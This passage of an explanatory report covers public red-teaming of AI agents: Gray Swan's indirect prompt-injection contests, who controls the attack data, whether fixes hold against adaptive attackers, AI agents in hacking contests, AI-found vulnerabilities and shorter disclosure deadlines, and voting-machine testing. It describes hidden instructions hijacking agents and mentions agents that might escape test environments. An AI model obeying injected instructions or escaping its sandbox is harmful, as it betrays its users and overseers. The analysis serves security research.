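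Researchers can also find that no company takes responsibility for their report. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reprints the replies its researchers got when they reported that models invent the names of online resources, which attackers can exploit in agents. Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" in May 2026 because it concerned a model's output in other companies' applications. The researchers also wrote to Anthropic's separate bounty for model flaws and had received no reply when they published. Elon Musk's xAI told them that its security bounty did not cover model behaviour and directed them to a safety mailbox, from which they received a standard acknowledgement.

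Each answer is defensible, since a security team can't fix a model's behavior and a model's vendor doesn't control every product built on it. But together they leave a gap where agents are most exposed, because an attack on an agent usually depends on both the model and the software around it.

### The Arena reopens in October 2026

Gray Swan repeated its indirect-injection contest several times in 2026. On 20 October it relaunched the Arena with a contest called IPI Black and its largest prize fund so far, $300,000. The money came from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. New tasks appeared each week until 2 November.

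The public Arena offers only models with their guardrails in place. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI laboratories, sometimes with the guardrails removed, where selected testers sign confidentiality agreements. Because agents can take actions, the company tests its simulated environments for ways out and watches for agents that might escape. A person must supervise each agent, and Gray Swan bans contestants who ignore one that misbehaves.

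Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says that IPI Black targeted agents in the software that customers actually use. That makes it a better example of public adversarial testing than the contest of late 2025, for which Gray Swan had asked vendors to switch off the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. It also makes progress harder to measure, because if attacks succeed less often, the reason may be the surrounding software rather than the model. The report gives no results from IPI Black.

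Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models had become much more robust. In 2024, he said, contestants broke some Chinese open models within minutes, and clever contestants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. He also said fewer people were now able and willing to do the work, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill. The best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking chatbots.

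His first claim is plausible, and differences between model generations are consistent with it. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But the comparison favours the newer model, because contestants had developed some of those attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody had yet had a chance to develop any against Gemini 3 Pro.

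The second claim is harder to check from attendance.

| Gray Swan contest | People | Attempts | Attempts per person | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, September to October 2024 | 631 | About 100,000 | About 160 | $40,000 |
| Agents, March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | About 900 | $171,800 |
| Agents, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | About 590 | $40,000 |

Attendance rose and fell with the prize money, so the drop in late 2025 does not by itself show a shortage of skill. The Arena's online community has stayed at about 15,000, although Fredrikson said this had taken a lot of work. Gray Swan also sells access to skilled testers, which gives Fredrikson a commercial reason to call them scarce. Still, two facts fit his account. The number of attempts per person was several times higher for agents than for chatbots, and Dziemian and colleagues found that a small number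 of skilled contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

Gray Swan has responded with beginners' challenges and training certificates. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become competent without years of experience. Other companies still advertise to everyone. In August 2026, CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) offered $100,000 in an online game about manipulating agents and said anyone who could type could play. Unlike a contest against real products, a game can adjust its difficulty to its players.

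### Who controls the results

The companies whose models are tested pay for these contests and are also Gray Swan's customers. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* offers AI laboratories challenges aimed at particular models and kinds of risk. When Gray Swan raised $40 million from investors, it named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. Voting-machine manufacturers likewise pay the laboratories that certify their products, but a public commission oversees those tests.

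Sponsors have a say in what contestants attack. Anthropic proposed the contest of late 2025, and OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and the UK institute helped design its tasks. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among the paper's co-authors, and Anthropic's models did best. Despite these ties, sponsorship does not seem to have helped any model's score. Contestants saw random pseudonyms instead of the models' names, and in most tasks a program checked what the agent had done. All the models failed, which was an unwelcome result for every sponsor with a model in the contest. Google DeepMind helped fund the next large contest after its model had come last.

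Sponsors also receive attack data that they can use in training, which may give them an advantage in the next contest over companies that stayed out. They can also influence which risks go untested. A laboratory that expects its agent to do badly at online shopping has little reason to propose a shopping contest, and the public would not notice that none was held.

Under the Arena's terms as of June 2025, Gray Swan and its partners get a permanent worldwide licence to use and share every entry for any purpose. Contestants may not discuss their attacks until the organisers have awarded all the prizes, unless a challenge has its own rules. This restriction resembles a disclosure window, but it ends with the contest, even if nobody has fixed the model.

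After the late-2025 contest, the data went to different places:

- Each participating laboratory received the attacks on its own models and on openly downloadable ones.
- The UK institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, received everything.
- The public received the testing software and 95 successful attacks, about 1% of the total. All 95 had beaten a downloadable Qwen model and failed against every closed model.

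Keeping the attacks secret is justified because those that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. But outsiders can't check the scores or study the attacks that matter most. The government bodies can, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that CAISI helped design the analysis and will use the data to improve its own tests. If CAISI or the UK institute reproduced a sample of the scores and published the result, the public would have an independent check on them without seeing the attacks.

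Other organisers have released more. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a contest that ran from December 2024 to February 2025, in which people attacked specific defences. The organisers published the dataset, as AI Village had done after its 2024 event. Both events show that organisers can publish their data, at least when the target is a demonstration system or an open model rather than an agent with millions of users.

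The public learns the least from private arenas, because the vendor decides what to report. The vendor can, however, test a more dangerous version of a model there and fix it before release. Reflection, which co-sponsored IPI Black, separately commissioned Gray Swan to test its Beam model and published a partly unfavorable summary, but a company with worse results could have published nothing.

### Do the repairs hold?

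Vendors can train a model to resist the attacks that contestants have found, but the evidence on whether it will resist new ones is discouraging. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers held a contest against ten models and five defences, and found that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past it. Dziemian and colleagues note that, for some of the defences that failed in this work, earlier reports had put attackers' success rate at zero.

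Beam's results show how the two kinds of test can differ. In Reflection's own tests, which used one fixed attack, hidden instructions succeeded about 3% of the time. A short warning in the agent's standing instructions cut that to 0.3% in one test and to zero in the other. Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learned partly from techniques that people had used in the Arena, could change its approach after each failure. Few of its attempts worked, but it eventually succeeded in most of the tasks. Gray Swan ran Beam in different software, so the comparison does not show that the warning failed. Still, a near-zero success rate for a fixed attack is little evidence that an agent can resist a persistent attacker.

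More data may not help if the attacks are too alike. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may be one attack repeated many times. The late-2025 contest gives this warning some support. Its organisers removed only exact duplicates, so changing one word made an attack count as new. They found a family of 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one person, that worked in 21 of the 41 tasks and on nine models. A vendor that blocked that family would have fixed a serious vulnerability but barely reduced the number of successful attacks.

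Successful attacks in that contest rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign of slowing. In ordinary bug bounties, discoveries usually slow within weeks. This may be partly because a bounty pays only once for each bug, while contestants could reuse an idea with new wording. The contest was too short to show when successful attacks would run out.

Meanwhile, AI laboratories are moving more of this work in-house. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that existing red teaming does not scale and that the company's latest models have outgrown the common robustness tests. OpenAI trained a model to attack its other models so it could find and fix weaknesses before release. An automated attacker can retest a repaired model the same day, which no public contest can do. But the vendor owns the attacker, so outsiders still have to find what it misses.

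Public contests could test repairs better than they do now. Gray Swan designs new tasks for each round, which stops vendors from preparing for old ones but makes it hard to tell whether a change in results comes from the model or the tasks. Organizers could distinguish the two by keeping a few secret tasks from one round to the next and letting new contestants attack the old and new versions of a model side by side.

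Dziemian and colleagues are more hopeful about limiting what an agent can do than about training it to resist every trick. For example, if an agent cannot send money until its user approves the payment, an attacker who fools the agent must also fool the user. A contest can test this kind of protection only if the organisers leave it on.

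## 2025 to 2026: AI finds the flaws and disclosure deadlines shorten

People attacked AI agents in Gray Swan's Arena, but in March 2025 Palisade Research entered agents as the attackers in hacking contests against human teams. By November 2026 AI models were finding vulnerabilities faster than programmers could fix them, and Google's Project Zero and Anthropic had announced shorter disclosure deadlines.

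### AI agents against human teams

These contests were capture-the-flag competitions. Each challenge has a deliberate weakness and a hidden piece of text, the flag, which a team can read only by exploiting the weakness. No judge is necessary, because having the flag shows that the team succeeded.

*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes the first contest, which Palisade ran with Hack The Box. Petrov and Volkov offered $7,500 to people who built agents, because they suspected that laboratories' own tests underestimated the models. In one earlier case, five weeks of work on the software around a model had raised its score on a set of hacking tasks from 40% to 92%.

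The organisers chose 20 challenges and expected an agent to solve about half. Four of the seven agents solved 19. The best agent finished 20th of 403 registered teams, which put it in the top 5%, or the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge. The fastest human teams kept pace with the agents and attributed their speed to years of practice with standard techniques.

A week later, agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, a harder contest with 8,129 registered teams. The best agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and finished 859th. Petrov and Volkov estimated from the results that agents had about an even chance of solving a challenge that took a typical contestant an hour.

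The company behind that agent, Alias Robotics, thought the final rank understated its ability. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that they stopped the agent after three hours, when it was 22nd. Later that year it briefly led more than 1,200 teams in a contest on industrial control systems, and finished sixth after they paused it halfway. They concluded that well-built agents had made this kind of contest a "solved game". But an agent that solves the easier challenges quickly will rank highest early on, and in the industrial contest it had stopped scoring almost four hours before the pause. The agent also won $50,000 in another contest, but every entrant was an AI, so that result doesn't show how it compares with people.

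Those agents are now far out of date. The contests were also easier than real testing in one respect, because contestants knew every challenge had a weakness. Someone examining a web browser does not know whether it has one, and has to convince the vendor that anything they find is real.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it said could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. It did not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners that would use the model for defensive work, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

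One early find was a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Ozment's evidence that repairs were reducing the number of vulnerabilities left in OpenBSD may partly have reflected the limits of the methods people used to find them.

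By 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outsiders could not check that total because most of the details were still secret. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

The argument for keeping the model closed is that it can both find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. Anthropic said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Coordinated disclosure gives a vendor time to fix a single flaw before it is made public. Giving major vendors the model first similarly gives them time to fix the flaws it finds before attackers have a comparable tool. That head start is temporary. Anthropic expected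 other companies to have similar models soon, and weaker ones were already on sale. Springer had exploited the ballot-numbering flaw in Georgia with an ordinary coding agent.

Project Glasswing left out many of the groups involved in earlier public testing. None of the 11 named partners makes voting machines, pacemakers or cars. Independent researchers, who found the worst problems in Diebold's touchscreens and the Jeep without the makers' help, had no general way to get access to the project's unusually good AI tool. A partner that examines its own product also decides what to publish, so most of the project's testing was private.

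In October Anthropic began offering three levels of access to its most capable models to security professionals who pass its checks. This admits many more testers, but Anthropic still chooses them. Requiring approval in advance favours people with institutional backing, as it does in the safe harbors proposed for AI research.

### From candidate to patch

Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read. This scanning is closer to public adversarial testing because Anthropic does not control the projects and publishes its findings once the disclosure window closes. It tracks the reports on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

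| Stage | What Anthropic counts | Total on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Possible vulnerabilities that a model has found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | Candidates that outside security firms have checked by hand | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | Reviewed candidates that the firms judged to be real | 6,009 |
| Reported after review | Confirmed vulnerabilities sent to the people who maintain the software | 1,862 |
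| Reported directly | Findings sent without the same outside check, which may include false alarms | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged | Reports that the maintainers have answered | 3,635 |
| Patched | Reported vulnerabilities for which the maintainers have released a repair | 629 |

The two kinds of report total 5,087, across 680 projects. The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but that includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix.

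More than 4,000 confirmed findings are not among the reports sent after review. Some were duplicates, but Anthropic says it and the firms have confirmed many vulnerabilities that they lack the capacity to report. About 28,000 other candidates have been neither reviewed nor reported. None of these unreported findings has a deadline, because the disclosure window opens only when the maintainer receives a report. They would be valuable to anyone who broke into Anthropic's records.

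Anthropic lets outsiders partly check the findings it is withholding. It publishes a list of hashes, one for each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a string of characters calculated from the details of the finding. Nobody can work out the vulnerability from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and see whether the result matches. Anthropic therefore can't change a finding later without the mismatch showing. The hash does not show that the finding is valid, and the dates in the list come from Anthropic's own records.

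The repair rate looks very low. By 22 May, Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports to 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of the vulnerabilities, or 6%, according to Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza* (2026). By 2 November, the share patched had risen to 12%.

Recent reports lower both percentages because they are counted immediately, before anyone has had time to act on them. If reports arrived at a steady rate for 180 days and every repair took 90 days, only half the vulnerabilities would have a patch on the last day, though all would eventually get one. Anthropic's total more than tripled between May and November, which means many of the reports were new.

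That is only part of the explanation, because the reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May were all at least 164 days old on 2 November. Even if all 629 patches had been for those 1,596 reports, 61% of the reports would have had no known patch. Some were presumably false alarms, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them. But many real vulnerabilities had probably gone unpatched for longer than the standard 90 days.

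Open-source software maintainers are often volunteers. Several told Anthropic in May that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Businesses repairing their own code moved faster, patching more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with a publicly available Anthropic model. Anthropic said that a serious vulnerability took two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only patched vulnerabilities, it leaves out the slowest cases.

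Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty, describes bottlenecks in both writing and installing patches. AI can draft a patch, but a person still has to make sure that it does not break something else. The dashboard does not measure installation. Moussouris argues that telling people to patch faster does not work when the queue is ten times longer than a year ago. She advises organisations to expose less of their software to attackers and get better at detecting intrusions. Her company sells help with handling vulnerability reports, but this advice works even before a patch exists.

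### The deadlines announced in November 2026

Project Zero changed its disclosure policy on 13 November, and Anthropic followed three days later. Project Zero had given vendors up to 90 days to fix a vulnerability, then allowed 30 more for users to install the patch. Anthropic had used a 90-day window. Project Zero's new policy is called "Full X", where X is the number of days between the report and publication.

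| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| New window | 90 days now, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for critical and high-severity vulnerabilities and 45 for others, if reported on or after 1 January 2027 |
| If the vendor releases a patch early | Publishes on the deadline anyway | Usually waits 30 days after the patch before publishing full technical details |
| If the vendor needs longer | Publishes on the deadline, apart from rare exceptions | May allow 14 more days if the vendor is making progress |
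| If attackers are already using the vulnerability | 7 days | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |

Project Zero and Anthropic both attribute their shorter disclosure deadlines to rediscovery. Writing for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) says language models have made it more likely that several people, including criminals, will find the same bug. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that the company is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. Neither gives a rate, but if a bug had a 50% chance of being rediscovered within a year, at a constant rate, the chance would be about 16% within 90 days and 5.5% within 30.

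Project Zero also had a practical reason for using a fixed date. It now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and agreeing with a vendor on whether a bug was fixed often took several messages. Software can apply a fixed date because no one has to negotiate it.

The two policies differ on whether to withhold vulnerability details after a patch comes out. Silvanovich argues that attackers with AI can find the vulnerability almost immediately by comparing the old and new versions of a program, so withholding the details creates a "false sense of secrecy". Anthropic still thinks a 30-day delay helps users who have not installed the patch. Project Zero is probably right about the most capable attackers, but it calls its own assumption of instant exploits imperfect, and less capable attackers may still need the published details.

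Before deciding, Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports most often. They mainly objected that a sudden change would expose unrepaired vulnerabilities to attackers. They also warned that programmers might neglect more serious bugs from other sources while rushing to fix those Project Zero had reported, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change over nearly 14 months, which does less to address the neglect of more serious bugs than the other two concerns.

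### Should serious flaws have shorter deadlines?

Project Zero gives every vulnerability the same deadline because it reasons that severity affects how much damage an attack would do but not how likely an attacker is to find the bug. That may be true, but the risk to users depends on both. A vendor that cannot fix everything in a month should start with the bugs that would do the most harm, and Anthropic's two deadlines encourage that. The difference between the two policies matters less than it seems, because Project Zero reports only fairly serious vulnerabilities.

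Anthropic's approach depends on severity ratings that people often dispute. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They agreed with the rating for 62% and judged about 9% not to be real vulnerabilities. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view when the two disagree about severity, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. A maintainer who needs more time can therefore gain 15 days by arguing that a bug is less serious, an incentive that a single deadline would remove.

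### When a repair takes longer than the window

Both policies allow for slow repairs. Project Zero has made exceptions for hardware flaws such as Spectre and Meltdown, which affected computer processors, and says it will do so again. Its standing policy allows an exception if publication would probably cause very widespread harm that a delay would help prevent. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and for flaws that require a change to a shared technical standard.

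Anthropic's policy also exempts findings that no person has reviewed. Direct reports made up 63% of its total in November, so many of its future reports may fall outside the new deadlines, depending on how much human review they get. In November Anthropic admitted that some serious vulnerabilities had passed the old 90-day deadline without publication, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

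The new disclosure deadlines would have been too short for nearly every repair described in earlier sections. Dominion's certified fix for its ballot scanners took almost seven months, the Jeep's update took nine, and the pacemaker firmware took a year. The 60 days in the FDA's 2016 guidance are twice Project Zero's eventual limit of 30 days. Researchers who copy the 30-day rule, as many copied the 90-day one, might not make exceptions for these products.

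When a vendor misses the deadline, its customers bear the risk. Disconnecting the product, as the FDA advised for Hospira's drug pumps, may protect them until a patch arrives, but it is less convenient. Even if the vendor releases a patch on day 30, a county remains exposed until its technicians install it.

At the assumed rediscovery rate of 50% a year, repairing a vulnerability on day 30 instead of day 90 avoids about a 10% chance that somebody else finds it in between. Publication almost guarantees that attackers learn of an unrepaired vulnerability, so to be worthwhile, the 30-day rule would have to bring forward about ten repairs for every vulnerability it exposed without one. The case for the rule is stronger if rediscovery is now much more common than assumed, as it may be for popular open-source programs that anyone can give to a model, and weaker for ballot scanners and implants,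 where rediscovery is probably rarer. Project Zero and Anthropic could help determine whether the rule is worthwhile by publishing their rediscovery rates for each kind of product.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

Some flaws can't be patched. If the mathematics behind an encryption method is weak, everyone who uses the method has to replace it, which can take years. AI companies faced this problem in late 2026 with two sets of findings that many people confused with each other.

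Anthropic published the first on 30 November. It concerned lattice-based cryptography, a leading form of post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. According to Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the new attack weakened the theory behind two planned methods but would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions". Publishing it therefore put nobody at immediate risk.

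The second set remains secret. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and told the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, urged that national security systems move immediately to post-quantum methods. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. He also reported that the Trump administration had asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so.

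Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA pushed back on 8 December on reports of a requested pause. But DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already set out their position in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but they announced no pause. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the post-quantum standards, and they promised to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

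Neither the companies nor the government named the affected methods, so people online spread rumours that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Rivals can also learn from a partial warning that there is something to find, which rain forest puppy had worried about in 2000. Still, the government could hardly have asked everyone to replace their encryption without giving some reason, and naming the methods would have helped attackers narrow their search.

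Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that people trust encryption because it has survived decades of open attack, and that nobody can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories. The two companies' separate discoveries support her second point, since a third group could presumably make them too. Her argument accounts less well for theft, because a spy could steal a laboratory's results years before anyone else would have found them. The case for continuing the research therefore depends on how well the laboratory guards its results.

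The new safeguards may also hinder the open testing that Goldwasser wants to protect. A model that refuses to help attack a common encryption method will refuse criminals, but also any academic cryptographers the company has not approved. Anthropic and OpenAI would then have a tool for testing the internet's encryption that most independent experts could not use.

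## Public trust, from the first Voting Village to the 2026 midterms

Rumours about broken encryption spread in December 2026 partly because nobody would say which methods were weak. Supporters of public hacking tests argue that secrecy also makes people suspicious of voting machines, so outsiders should examine the machines and publish what they find. Opponents answer that public hacking frightens people away from systems that are safe enough. Votebeat (2024), a news site about elections, argued that DEF CON had repeatedly led to misleading coverage, and that people who say Donald Trump won the 2020 election often cite it.

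### Trust and trustworthiness

A fall in public confidence after a hacking test does not by itself show that the test did harm, because people may have learned that a system they trusted was not trustworthy. A Virginian who lost confidence in the WinVote after hearing that a visitor took control of it over Wi-Fi was right to do so. A Floridian who concluded from the children's contest that hackers could change the state's official count was wrong, but a survey would record both as a loss of trust.

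An experiment could tell the two claims apart. Researchers would randomly assign voters to read that hackers had found a serious flaw, that they had found nothing serious, or that officials had refused to allow a test. A control group would read nothing about voting machines. If public hacking frightens people needlessly, readers should lose confidence even in a system with paper ballots and good audits. If secrecy makes people suspicious, a refusal should reduce confidence more than a repaired flaw does. The researchers would have to survey the voters again some weeks later to see whether the effect lasted.

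### What the experiments found

Several studies come close to this design, but none showed people a public hacking test. In the closest one, according to Georgia Tech's *Cyberattacks Shake Voters’ Trust in Elections, Regardless of Party*, researchers surveyed more than 3,000 voters before and after the 2024 US presidential election and showed them realistic but invented news reports. Some voters saw reports of a cyberattack on election systems, some saw reports of an attack on other infrastructure such as the power grid, and a control group saw neither.

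Reports of attacks lowered trust among supporters of both parties. Democrats, whose candidate lost, reacted most strongly, and two-thirds of them became more sceptical of the result. Even an attack on the power grid made people doubt the election. Belief in the accuracy of the count fell nearly twice as much among voters who had used digital machines as among those who had voted by mail.

The power-grid result supports opponents of public hacking, because such an attack is almost no evidence of whether officials counted the votes correctly. A voter quoted in *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) reasoned similarly that people who could hack pacemakers and insulin pumps would surely find a way to hack voting machines. But the invented reports described incidents, while a hacker village demonstrates only vulnerabilities and exploits, so its effect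 on trust may be smaller unless the audience misses the difference.

The best real case comes from the Netherlands, which withdrew its voting machines after a controversy in 2006 and 2007 over their security. *Trust and distrust in electoral technologies* (2024) reports that the share of voters with high trust in the machines fell from 84% to 69%. In 2010, however, 47% of respondents preferred machines and 24% preferred paper. The controversy evidently did not turn the public against machines for good, perhaps because the debate hardly reached beyond experts. Some loss of trust was reasonable, since one of the weaknesses had shown that the machines did not meet legal requirements. Comparing surveys from before and after cannot show how much of the fall in trust was caused by the news about security.

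There is less evidence about secrecy. Ryan Shandler, who co-wrote a study of how uncertainty about cyberattacks shapes public opinion, told Georgia Tech (2024) that people imagine something much worse than reality and that "it's the lack of information that scares them". He was talking about attacks between countries. None of these studies compared voters whose officials had refused a test with voters whose officials had allowed one.

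Researchers have studied whether reassurance works. Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025) describes a study in which people learned how officials secure elections before they encountered claims of fraud. Scientific American reported that the rate of false beliefs was 19.5% in the control group, 10.6% among people who got a simple explanation, and 12.3% among those who were also warned that false claims were coming.

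Warnings seem to help only slightly against rumours about voting machines in particular. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) tested warnings about several election rumours on 4,293 people. Among those assigned to the voting-machine rumour, average confidence that their own ballot would be counted correctly fell during the experiment from 7.9 to 7.5 out of 10 with a warning, and from 7.9 to 7.4 without one.

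The benefit may not last either. UC San Diego researchers found that videos about election security raised trust even when viewers then saw claims of fraud, but the effect was gone a week later. In Texas, a real information campaign aimed at conservative voters during the 2024 election did not raise their general confidence, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*.

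Politicians probably influence public trust more than hackers or videos do. States United's *Tracking Attitudes About Voters' Confidence in Elections* attributes a change in confidence after the 2024 election partly to prominent officials who stopped denying election results once their side won.

MIT Election Lab (2023) concluded in a review that confidence seems easier to damage than to strengthen, and these results fit that view. Opponents of public hacking therefore have the better evidence on one point, that alarming news about computers can quickly lower trust in elections. This does not mean officials should hide flaws, because the experiments measured beliefs, and a hidden flaw leaves votes exposed whatever people believe. Because all of this evidence concerns elections, it is a poor guide to how patients or AI users would react. The pacemaker patients who declined an update, for example,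 may have distrusted the repair more than the device.

### What Mojave Research found in Puerto Rico

In 2025 Mojave Research, a small company in Reston, Virginia, faced repercussions after its test of a voting system produced a politically unwelcome result. The company had never tested an election system, but it was already doing unrelated work for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. That spring ODNI asked it to copy and examine a Dominion system used in Puerto Rico's 2024 elections, without supervision from Dominion.

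The purpose of the Puerto Rico voting machine investigation by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) was disputed from the start. Sources told Reuters that officials wanted to investigate claims that Venezuela had hacked the island's machines, but ODNI denied this and said it was looking for vulnerabilities (*US spy chief’s office investigated voting machines in Puerto Rico*, 2026). An unnamed former intelligence official told CNN that ODNI had neither the authority nor the expertise for such work.

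Mojave spent about six weeks on the analysis, in the basement of its chief executive, Jason Wareham. Defense One's *The government was ready to expand its voting-security work* gives the fullest account of the results:

- The commercial software on the system had at least 12 vulnerabilities rated high or critical, and the team successfully exploited five of them. None was new, and all had patches, some released well before the election.
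- Some passwords were easy to crack, and others were written into the software.
- Critical computers had their firewalls switched off.
- Working cellular modems offered a way into software that was supposed to be isolated.

The team found no evidence that anyone had used these weaknesses or altered votes, but this does not prove that nobody had. Wareham called the roughly 100-page report preliminary and wanted another six months to a year to study the data. The team had also examined only one manufacturer's system, in one place. Mojave's chief technology officer, Manbir Gulati, suspected that other manufacturers' machines had similar problems but said the team had not tested enough of them to know.

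Mojave gave ODNI its report in July 2025 and recommended a programme of repairs. Landay, Banco and Stewart reported for Reuters in April 2026 that the programme included tests of more machines, a task force to advise states on patches, money to install them and penalties for states that refused. One source thought the states would have to start in May to finish before the November midterm elections. The reporters' sources knew of no effort by the administration to deal with the problems.

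### Two accounts of how the work ended

Mojave's executives say they lost the work partly because they had not found fraud. They say ODNI had been preparing to expand the team from about 10 people to about 60 and had provided money for equipment. Wareham says the pressure came from a "White House-adjacent" group that wanted him to declare that Trump had really won in 2020, not from the ODNI staff who supervised the team.

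He named Kurt Olsen, a lawyer whom Trump had enlisted to re-examine that election. According to Landay and colleagues' sources, Olsen believed that Dominion's machines contained malicious code controlled by Venezuela, and told the team it was "clearly doing it wrong" when it could not find any. The sources also say that in September 2025 he sent Trump a message accusing Mojave of secretly taking money from George Soros, a billionaire Democratic donor. Wareham, a Republican, denied this in a sworn declaration and sent ODNI the company's financial records. Soros's foundation said it had never heard of the firm. In October, Mojave received an email saying that ODNI had ordered it to stop work. Lyngaas reports in *When they didn’t find fraud while testing a voting machine* that CNN reviewed the email and the declaration.

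ODNI officials said the contract ended only because Mojave had completed its analysis. An ODNI official said Olsen had not been involved in the agency's examination of the Puerto Rico system but did not dispute that he had dealt with the agency on voting security, according to Reuters' *Trump’s ‘Stop the Steal’ lawyer pushed for voter fraud evidence* (2026). A White House spokesman called the reporting "misinformation" from a few disgruntled leakers. Olsen did not respond to reporters' questions.

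The two accounts are partly consistent, since Mojave had delivered its report by July. But the stop-work order suggests that some work remained, and ODNI doesn't say in its explanation why it dropped the expansion Mojave describes. The documents reporters have seen do not show who decided to end the work or why. Wareham said he had no direct proof that the White House removed the company because of its findings, and that he had heard of Olsen's role from someone else.

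Wareham and Gulati presented the findings at the Voting Village on 7 August 2026, three months before the midterms, but the report was still unpublished. Liberty Vote, which had bought Dominion, said it could not comment on a report it had not received. Gulati said the company had told Mojave it would make no changes before November. *CEE cualifica a Liberty Vote USA y ES&S para próxima fase* (Ruiz Kuilan, 2026) reports that Puerto Rico's election commission qualified Liberty Vote and ES&S in early November for the next stage of its selection of ballot scanners. Voters there could hardly judge that choice without knowing what was wrong with the machines they had already used.

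### The secret request to CISA

At about the time that ODNI approached Mojave, political appointees at the Department of Homeland Security asked CISA for a test that the public might never have heard of, according to *Trump Appointees Asked a Federal Cybersecurity Agency* (Mannix and Clark, 2026). They wanted CISA to acquire a voting machine secretly, hack it, and report the results for the White House. This account comes from two former officials.

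CISA normally tells a manufacturer when it finds a flaw, but ProPublica reported that this time the appointees told the agency not to. One former official feared that the White House could keep the results "in their back pocket" and use them to reject an election it did not like. CISA's staff repeatedly said the job was impossible, partly because the people who could do it had just been laid off, and the appointees eventually gave up.

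Buying a machine in secret is not suspicious in itself. MedSec bought its pacemaker equipment on eBay, and a maker that knows about a test can prepare a special machine for it. But there is no good security reason to hide a flaw for long from the only company that can repair it. The former official's suspicion about the motive remains unconfirmed, since nobody ran the test and there were no results to misuse.

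The episode may still have affected security. CISA lost about a third of its staff in Trump's second term, and some state election authorities told ProPublica that they no longer trusted the administration enough to share information with the agency. If a state finds a flaw and doesn't share it, other states cannot check for it.

### What makes a test believable

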